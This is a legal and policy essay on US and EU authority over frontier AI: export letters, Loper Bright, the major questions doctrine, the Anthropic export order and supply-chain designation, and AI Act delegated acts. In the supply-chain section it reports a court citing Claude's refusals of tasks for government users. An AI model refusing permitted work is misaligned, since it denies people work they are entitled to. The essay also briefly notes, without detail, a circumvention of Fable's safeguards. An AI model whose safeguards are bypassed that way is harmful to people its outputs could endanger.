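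President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). BIS had not finished the reporting rule, which AGORA's database of AI laws still listed as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The revocation withdrew Biden's instruction but left in place the power behind it, which BIS held under the DPA and an earlier order on defence resources. Another president could send out a new survey without asking Congress, as long as Congress keeps renewing the DPA, which is temporary.

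### The Diffusion Rule

BIS published the second measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the public commented afterwards. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The comment period ended the same day, so BIS could not have considered all the objections before companies had to comply. BIS announced a later compliance date for some provisions, one year after publication.

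The rule created a worldwide licensing requirement for exports of advanced AI chips (Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*). It largely exempted 18 close allies and partners, and capped the computing power that most other countries, including India and Switzerland, could import. Sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely blocked.

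BIS also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, but published weights were exempt. The rule also set tiered security requirements for anyone seeking authorisation to receive the most advanced technology (Mayer Brown, 2025).

BIS justified these controls on national security and foreign policy grounds and relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export rules from notice and comment. The controls were a much heavier burden than a quarterly report, but their legal basis was firmer in one respect, because the 2018 statute expressly provides for export licences and covers technology as well as goods. Congress had plainly given the executive some kind of licensing power, so challengers would have had to argue about the scale of the rule.

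On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement rule later. The announcement was enough to stop the rule, much as Trump's promise not to prosecute had been enough to suspend the TikTok statute. It also meant that the government did not have to defend the rule in court, so exporters and the next administration were left without a ruling on how far the 2018 act reaches.

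### *Loper Bright* and the end of deference

When Biden signed the 2023 order, American judges still followed *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required them to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. This helped agencies apply old statutes to new technology, because a statute from 1950 is bound to be unclear about machines that nobody had imagined.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024. A federal agency had required herring fishing companies to pay for the observers who monitored the catch on their boats. The fisheries statute did not settle who should pay in that fishery, and lower courts had deferred to the agency. Chief Justice Roberts held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They must find the best reading of an unclear text even when the subject is technical.

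Agencies kept some latitude in court after *Loper Bright*. Judges can still give weight to an agency's expertise, especially if it has held the same view for a long time. A statute can also expressly leave a decision to an agency's discretion, and the judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion. *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of law, so it did not change the more lenient review of an agency's factual judgements. The decision would help a developer argue that the DPA does not cover AI safety tests, but it would not help much in challenging the 10^26 threshold as too low.

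The Court may also let some deference survive elsewhere. According to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*, Justice Gorsuch worried that deference to the US Sentencing Commission's reading of its own guidelines could blow a "pretty big hole" in the new approach, but his colleagues seemed less concerned.

### Net neutrality: one text, three classifications

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging others for priority. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to enforce it through the Communications Act of 1934. Congress had last substantially revised that law in 1996, when most internet users connected over a telephone line.

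The revised act divides services into two classes. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the user's choosing without changing it, as a telephone company does, and the FCC can regulate its provider strictly. An "information service" offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming" or otherwise processing information, and the FCC has much less power over its provider. A broadband provider arguably does both, because it carries a video to a customer's laptop but also looks up the website's address and may store copies of popular pages. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not impose the main net neutrality duties while it classified broadband as an information service.

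The FCC's Democratic majority reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in February 2015 and adopted strong net neutrality rules, which an appeals court upheld the next year. In December 2017 a new Republican majority reversed the classification and repealed the rules, and in 2019 the same court upheld most of that decision. The two rulings were consistent because under *Chevron* the court only had to decide whether each FCC reading of the statute was reasonable. In April 2024 a Democratic majority restored the rules.

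The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* two months later. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati suspended the restored rules in August and struck them down on 2 January 2025. It held that broadband was an information service and that, after *Loper Bright*, it did not have to defer to the FCC's view. Congress had not changed the relevant definitions during the dispute.

Deference had allowed each new FCC majority to change the rules without a new statute, but internet companies could not plan past the next election. The 2025 ruling made the meaning of the text more stable but much harder to correct. A later FCC that wanted to restore the 2015 rules would need Congress to act or a higher court to rule differently. *Loper Bright* therefore weakens the argument that agency rules can keep pace with technology better than legislation can, at least for rules that depend on a debatable reading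 of a statute, because the agency may get to choose its reading only once.

The FCC may soon have a similar problem with AI. In December 2025 Trump directed its chairman to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). A chatbot that writes answers fits the words "generating" and "transforming" even better than broadband does. The 2019 ruling is also an obstacle. The judges rejected the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws because the agency had given up its own power to regulate broadband in that way.

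### The major questions doctrine

Under *Loper Bright*, a court starts with no presumption in favour of either side. The major questions doctrine puts the burden on the government to show clear authorisation from Congress, and a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. The Sixth Circuit relied on this doctrine when it suspended the net neutrality rules, although its final judgment did not depend on it.

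Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine* traces the modern doctrine to a 2000 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco as a drug. The Court first adopted the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had used its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to push the whole country away from coal. A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court held that the education secretary's power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not allow him to cancel $430 billion of debt.

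In each of these cases, the statute's wording could have covered what the agency did. Cancelling a debt, for example, is arguably one way to waive it. But the Court doubted that Congress would have delegated such a large decision in such general terms.

A large rule can still survive in court. In January 2022 the Court blocked the workplace safety agency's requirement that 84 million workers be vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, it allowed a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a general power to set safety conditions for hospitals. Health officials had long imposed conditions of that type, while the workplace agency had never imposed a similar requirement. An AI regulator would want to show that its rule resembles something the agency has done before.

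### What the Court decided about emergency tariffs

The Court returned to the doctrine in a case about tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on almost every trading partner. The rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 per cent. Small businesses and twelve states sued. The Court had to decide whether the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation includes the power to tax imports.

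On 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. He reasoned that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. None of the other verbs listed with "regulate", such as "block" and "prohibit", lets the president raise revenue.

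The majority held nothing beyond that, and it expressly declined to define what else the president may do to regulate imports. It gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the listed powers allow. A ban on renting American computing power to a foreign AI company raises no revenue, so this part of the decision would not invalidate it.

Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They thought Congress would not have given away its power over taxation in vague language, and took it as further evidence that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years. They also rejected an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts quoted a warning from 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that the first IEEPA emergency, over the hostages in Iran, was still in force more than four decades later.

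Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. Gorsuch replied that they were applying it under another name. He pointed out that in the cases on vaccines, coal and student loans, the justices in this camp had read broad words as broadly as possible. His criticism has some merit, although a justice can consistently think that "modify" covers cancelling a loan and "regulate" does not cover a tax.

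The three justices who favored the doctrine also disagreed about what it is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role, while Barrett sees it as common sense about how people give instructions. The difference could matter for AI because a judge who takes Gorsuch's view might reject the most natural reading of a statute as not clear enough, which Barrett is wary of.

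Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought IEEPA's wording was clear enough, partly because President Nixon had imposed tariffs in 1971 under an older act with the same words. He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where the Court had never used it. In his view, Congress deliberately gives presidents wide discretion in dealing with other countries because nobody can predict what a crisis will require, and it can take the power back by amending the law or withholding funds. He added that the doctrine is partly meant to stop Congress from giving away too much power, but the Court has always tolerated broader grants of power over foreign affairs.

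Roberts's best answer was that Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both houses. Kavanaugh is right that either house can withhold money, but a tariff or an export ban costs the government little to run. Roberts limited his argument on principle to peacetime tariffs, which belong to Congress alone, and left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

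Three justices rejected an exception to the doctrine for tariffs, three wanted one for foreign affairs generally, and three did not need to decide the question. The Court therefore has not settled whether the doctrine applies to a statute on export controls or foreign technology.

After his administration lost under one older statute, Trump soon announced new tariffs under another, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps them at 15 per cent for 150 days. No earlier president had used section 122 to impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's own lawyers had told a lower court that the section had no "obvious application" to trade deficits.

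### A licence for frontier models

Suppose the Commerce Department required a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and refused the licence if tests showed that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI stops short of formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the department would need authority from an existing statute. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a plausible choice.

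The DPA's information provision would not be enough, because it lets the government ask questions but not forbid anything. Government lawyers would turn to another section, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for the national defence. They would argue that data centres are facilities and that a licence is a condition on their use. *Learning Resources* could also give them some help. The majority had to explain why an older precedent let presidents charge fees on imported oil under a statute that mentioned only adjusting imports. One of its reasons was that the oil statute let the president take whatever action "he deems necessary". IEEPA lacks that wording, but the DPA has something similar. Congress wrote the DPA broadly because it could not know what the next war would require, and a model that could help with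 a biological attack is much more closely related to national defence than student loans are to an epidemic.

The developers would reply that allocating naturally means deciding who gets scarce goods, such as sending steel to tank factories before car factories, not deciding whether a product may exist. When Congress wants the government to approve something in advance, it explicitly creates a licence and sets out the criteria, as it did for new drugs and nuclear reactors. The majority found the same pattern in the tariff statutes. Kavanaugh's four factors also mostly favour the developers. The government would be claiming a new power under a 1950 statute, the department had claimed only a right to information in 2024, and the wording is indirect. The remaining factor, whether the subject suits the agency's expertise, helps the government somewhat, since BIS has worked on AI thresholds and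 runs a large export licensing system.

The developers would probably win. The rule would govern releases inside the United States, so the dissenters' exception for foreign affairs would be hard to invoke. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito had also joined the majorities in the coal and student loan cases. Even if Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson read the DPA broadly, the government would need two more votes, and it could not rely on deference to its reading of the statute to get them.

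A narrower rule would have a better chance in court. If the department required a licence only for sending closed weights abroad, as the Diffusion Rule did, it could rely on a statute that expressly provides for licences, and three justices would be inclined not to apply the major questions doctrine. A reporting duty would be safer than either licence, because the DPA expressly mentions reports.

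Neither alternative deals well with a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. A report would not stop the release, and the Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

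## The 2026 US export-control order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. The Defense Production Act probably would not have allowed the government to require a licence for releasing frontier models domestically, but the department got much the same result under export law by sending a private letter to one company. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

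### From voluntary review to compulsory licence

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both people who repair flaws and people who exploit them. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. It also gave officials until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because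 he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered both models and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

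The government and the company agreed that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the weakness. He said the weakness could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which account was more accurate.

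Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, after deciding that there were enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic could now offer that model to organisations on a list attached to the letter and to their foreign staff. Its own foreign employees could use it again. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June (Cyber Security News 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

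Trump's executive order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause means only that the order itself creates no licensing power, and another clause preserves whatever authority departments have under other laws. The letter therefore did not legally contradict the clause, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it a stark contradiction. Still, a developer who read the order on 2 June would not have expected to need a licence ten days later. The Brennan Center makes a better objection, that the Commerce Department acted before the classified tests could have existed, although Trump had given it only a consultative role in designing them.

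### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls normally work through published lists of goods, countries and customers, which companies check before shipping. The rules also forbid sales that a company knows will serve certain dangerous purposes. An "is informed" letter covers sales that neither the lists nor this rule would catch. The name comes from the regulations, which require a licence once BIS has informed a company that it needs one. The Federal Register (2008) describes such provisions in the existing rules on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has more recently used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

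The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposes a licence requirement by deciding that exporting an item carries an "unacceptable risk" of helping a prohibited user or purpose, and notifying the company in writing. The company then needs a licence even if it knows of no suspicious customer. It can stop exporting or apply for a licence, but under the bureau's published text of the provision Lutnick used, officials start from a presumption of denial. The regulation sets no end date for the requirement, so the company has to persuade BIS to lift it.

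The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter to Anthropic, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said the government had assessed the risk itself. When members asked who had done the assessment, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

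Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was 15 CFR 744.22(b), a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The regulation fits the fear that Chinese military hackers would use Mythos, but it is a much weaker basis for requiring a licence for a hospital in Canada. Mayer Brown calls the order's worldwide scope unprecedented. The government's best answer is that the regulation also covers "diversion", and people can share an online account across borders far more easily than they can smuggle a machine.

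The other ground was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technology and gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example. Congress had therefore expressly approved controls by letter, while the government lacked such approval for most of the old statutes it had stretched to cover AI. But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified under an earlier subsection, through a process that must include a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If he had not, this ground was weak, and the order depended on the regulation about military intelligence.

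The 2018 act also frees BIS from most of the procedures that bind other agencies. With two exceptions elsewhere in the statute, section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the act from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires notice and comment, and from sections 701 to 706, which give people a general right to sue agencies and let judges set aside arbitrary decisions. BIS therefore did not need to show good cause for skipping public comment, and Anthropic could not have used the *State Farm* test to demand a reasoned explanation. The president must tell two congressional committees in advance about amendments to the export regulations, but a letter to one company does not amend them.

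The exemption does not rule out constitutional claims. American judges also sometimes hear a claim that an official acted entirely outside a statute, even when the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. That claim is hard to win because an ordinary misreading of the statute is usually not enough. *Loper Bright* may not help a challenger much either, because the Supreme Court based that decision on section 706, one of the sections from which Congress exempted export controls.

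### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter was lawful only if Anthropic exported something when it answered a foreign user's question. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued three days after the order that the government had a plausible case. The regulations cover physical goods and "technology", which means certain kinds of information. Under their deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

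Export controls fit a model's weights best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use a model online. A control on weights alone would therefore have affected almost nobody except the company's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

Rozenshtein sees a more useful argument in the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information "necessary" for developing or using other controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable gave someone in another country the missing instructions for building such a tool, Anthropic would arguably have exported technology. But most answers contain no such instructions. To justify stopping all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch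 the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

The case against the order appeared on the Harvard Law Review's blog after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick named the two models as the controlled items. He did not mention particular outputs or say which other controlled items the models would help people develop. The government therefore can't easily defend this letter with the argument about the models' answers, and is left arguing that Anthropic "releases" a model whenever it lets a foreigner use it.

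BIS had interpreted release more narrowly in a 2016 rule, which explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the reply but not the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS had also taken the view that using software over the internet is not an export of that software. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Cloud companies had relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter.

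The government could reply that AI models differ from ordinary cloud software because of distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic had itself complained that Chinese laboratories were doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the original source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison works for foreigners inside the United States but is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. However, Anthropic was not sending users abroad the program in any form.

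Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also mention the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote use of American technology. The House passed it in January 2026. The bill is only modest evidence that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency may already have.

The critics have the better argument about the wording of the regulations. The government would have had a stronger legal position if its letter had listed specific kinds of hacking assistance as controlled technology, and Anthropic might then have kept Fable running with stricter filters. But judges can uphold a strained reading when they ask only whether an official has plainly exceeded the statute. The major questions doctrine might not help a challenger either, because three justices would not apply it to foreign affairs.

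### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The only reported challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have applied to it even if Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from American ones. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company said it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension, the type of harm interim relief is meant to prevent.

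Legion argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also invoked IEEPA's exception for informational materials, which had helped TikTok's users in 2020. Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, but Legion could still use this argument because the 2018 act does not let the government restrict exports that the exception protects. The argument depended on whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials, which is debatable. The claim that access is not an export did not depend on that question.

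Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before any judge ruled on it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the question had been whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Judges had time to block the 2020 bans on WeChat and TikTok before they began because the bans came with notice, but a court can't do the same with a letter that takes effect on receipt.

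Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". It needed the same officials to approve the return of its main products, and negotiation was likely to be quicker than a lawsuit. So the company that the order harmed most directly, and that knew the facts best, had good reason not to challenge it in court.

### The unpublished framework

The government still has the power it used to issue the June order, even though the order has been withdrawn. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's executive order. The voluntary framework therefore resembles the guidance that firms obey because the agency can hurt them in other ways.

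OpenAI's experience that summer shows how such a system might operate. On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress regards this as a de facto licensing system. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be cautious with a powerful model, so its compliance does not prove that it acted out of fear. But it had just seen the government take its main competitor's products off the market.

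The administration said it finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The organisation also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Congressional Research Service points out that the executive order does not define "covered frontier model".

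There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, and a public description of a weak safeguard would help attackers. Neither reason applies to the framework's legal basis or the names of the participating companies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public would struggle to find out if it did under a secret framework.

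### The supply-chain designation

Much of the suspicion about the June letter came from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department began insisting on a contract that allowed all lawful uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree at a meeting on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and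 Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The government relied on two procurement statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no hearing beforehand. She also held that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond the statute. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it covered. Officials had since conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, and the department had kept negotiating for a contract with Anthropic even though it called the company a danger.

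The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an agency exclude a product that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains restrictions into Claude, and that Claude had sometimes refused tasks for government users. A disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI policy.

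The two judges disagreed more about the facts than about the law. Lin found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, not in the software, and that the refusals at one health agency had come from the ordinary commercial version of Claude. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from anyone, but objected to the extra punishment, especially the ban on unrelated business with contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

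No court has found that the same hostility motivated the export order. Hegseth did celebrate the order in public, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the difference in treatment may have an innocent explanation, because OpenAI agreed to the government's request and, according to Sacks, Anthropic did not. The order's quick withdrawal also fits poorly with a plan to ruin the company.

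The matter could not be settled without the government's reasons, which the export statute did not require it to give. The stricter procurement statute in the D.C. case requires an agency head to explain in writing why an exclusion is necessary and why milder measures would not be enough. The supplier must have a chance to respond, though in urgent cases this can come after the exclusion, and it can then petition the appeals court within 60 days. These steps gave the judges reasons to examine, though they did not guarantee Anthropic a win. Both courts ruled within seven months of the first action.

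### The November rule on remote use of chips

BIS acted more openly in November, when it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. A Chinese developer that cannot import such chips can rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre, for example. The new rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

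This design avoids most of the June letter's problems. The licence applies to the chips, which are plainly goods, and depends on what the data centre does with them, so BIS does not have to argue that a person in Beijing receives an export by logging in. The rule is also public and covers every operator in the same position.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited public participation by issuing the order as an interim final rule, which did not wait for comments. It put the text on display on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which weakens the usual argument that agencies make rules because they have the expertise. But the exemption from notice and comment let the government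 make the rule binding within three days while keeping its text public.

A letter is still faster, because officials must draft a general rule before they can publish it. If the weakness in Fable had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting even two weeks could have been a serious mistake. The government acted three days after the launch, whereas the Biden administration needed 88 days to send developers a survey. Lutnick could also reverse his decision quickly once he was satisfied with the safeguards. But the order was so broad that it also cut off users with no connection to the threat, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models for dangers at the time.

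A letter is therefore easiest to justify as a stopgap. Just Security notes that these letters often come before public restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have placed models with certain abilities in a holding category for items not yet on the control list, which would have given every developer the same technical threshold. Instead, BIS withdrew the letter without publishing a standard. In July Kessler said only that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Other developers still did not know which abilities or weaknesses could lead the government to take a model off the market overnight.

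## The European Union: powers to update the AI Act without a new law

American officials had to find their powers over AI in statutes about wartime production, exports and emergencies. The European Union instead passed the AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, revise many of its details. This avoids most arguments about whether an old law covers a new technology. But the Commission has used these powers slowly, and when it wanted to postpone the Act's main duties in 2025, it had to ask for a new law.

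### Delegated acts, implementing acts, guidelines and codes

The strongest of these tools is the delegated act, which lets the Commission change the text of the statute itself. British ministers hold similar "Henry VIII powers" over online safety law. Under Chapter XI of the AI Act, the Commission must first consult experts from each member state. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, and the act takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Neither can amend the act, but either can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The Commission received most of these powers for five years from August 2024, and they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

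An implementing act sets out how to apply the statute uniformly across the EU without changing its text. A committee of national officials votes on the draft and can block it with a large enough majority. Parliament has no veto. In March 2025 the Commission used an implementing act to set up a panel of independent scientists to advise on general-purpose models. Another covers how the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, will run its cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to the draft of that act.

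Guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice can disagree with them. Codes of practice are voluntary. Outside experts draft them with companies and other interested groups. The codes describe practical ways to meet duties that the Act states only in general terms.

### What the Commission can change alone

The most important list that the Commission can change is Annex III, which names high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Developers of systems for these uses will have to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission may add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as dangerous as those already listed. It may remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not lower the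 overall level of protection.

The Commission could therefore add a new kind of software for ranking job applicants, but it probably could not add companion chatbots, because none of the eight areas covers them. Parliament wanted to let the Commission change the areas too, Verfassungsblog noted in 2023, but the final text left that power with the legislature. Delegated acts can also revise the technical documents that developers must prepare, parts of the procedure for checking high-risk systems, and the criteria for identifying models with systemic risk.

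The European Commission cannot change the list of banned practices, the size of the fines or the dates on which duties begin. In its first yearly review of the two lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission sorted 3,791 incidents that an international database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. It found many involving sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and concluded that the existing bans did not cover the systems that made them. The Commission could only report this gap, so Parliament and the Council closed it in an amending law that summer. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

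The review also found many political disinformation campaigns. These fall within an existing area, democratic processes, but do not clearly match any listed use, so the Commission could have considered a delegated act. It chose instead to keep monitoring them and to address them in guidelines. Most of the governments it consulted wanted no changes yet, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and nobody had experience of enforcing them. That is reasonable, but it meant that delegated acts, the Act's quickest tool, went unused while officials waited for those duties to take effect. The evidence was a year old by the time the review appeared.

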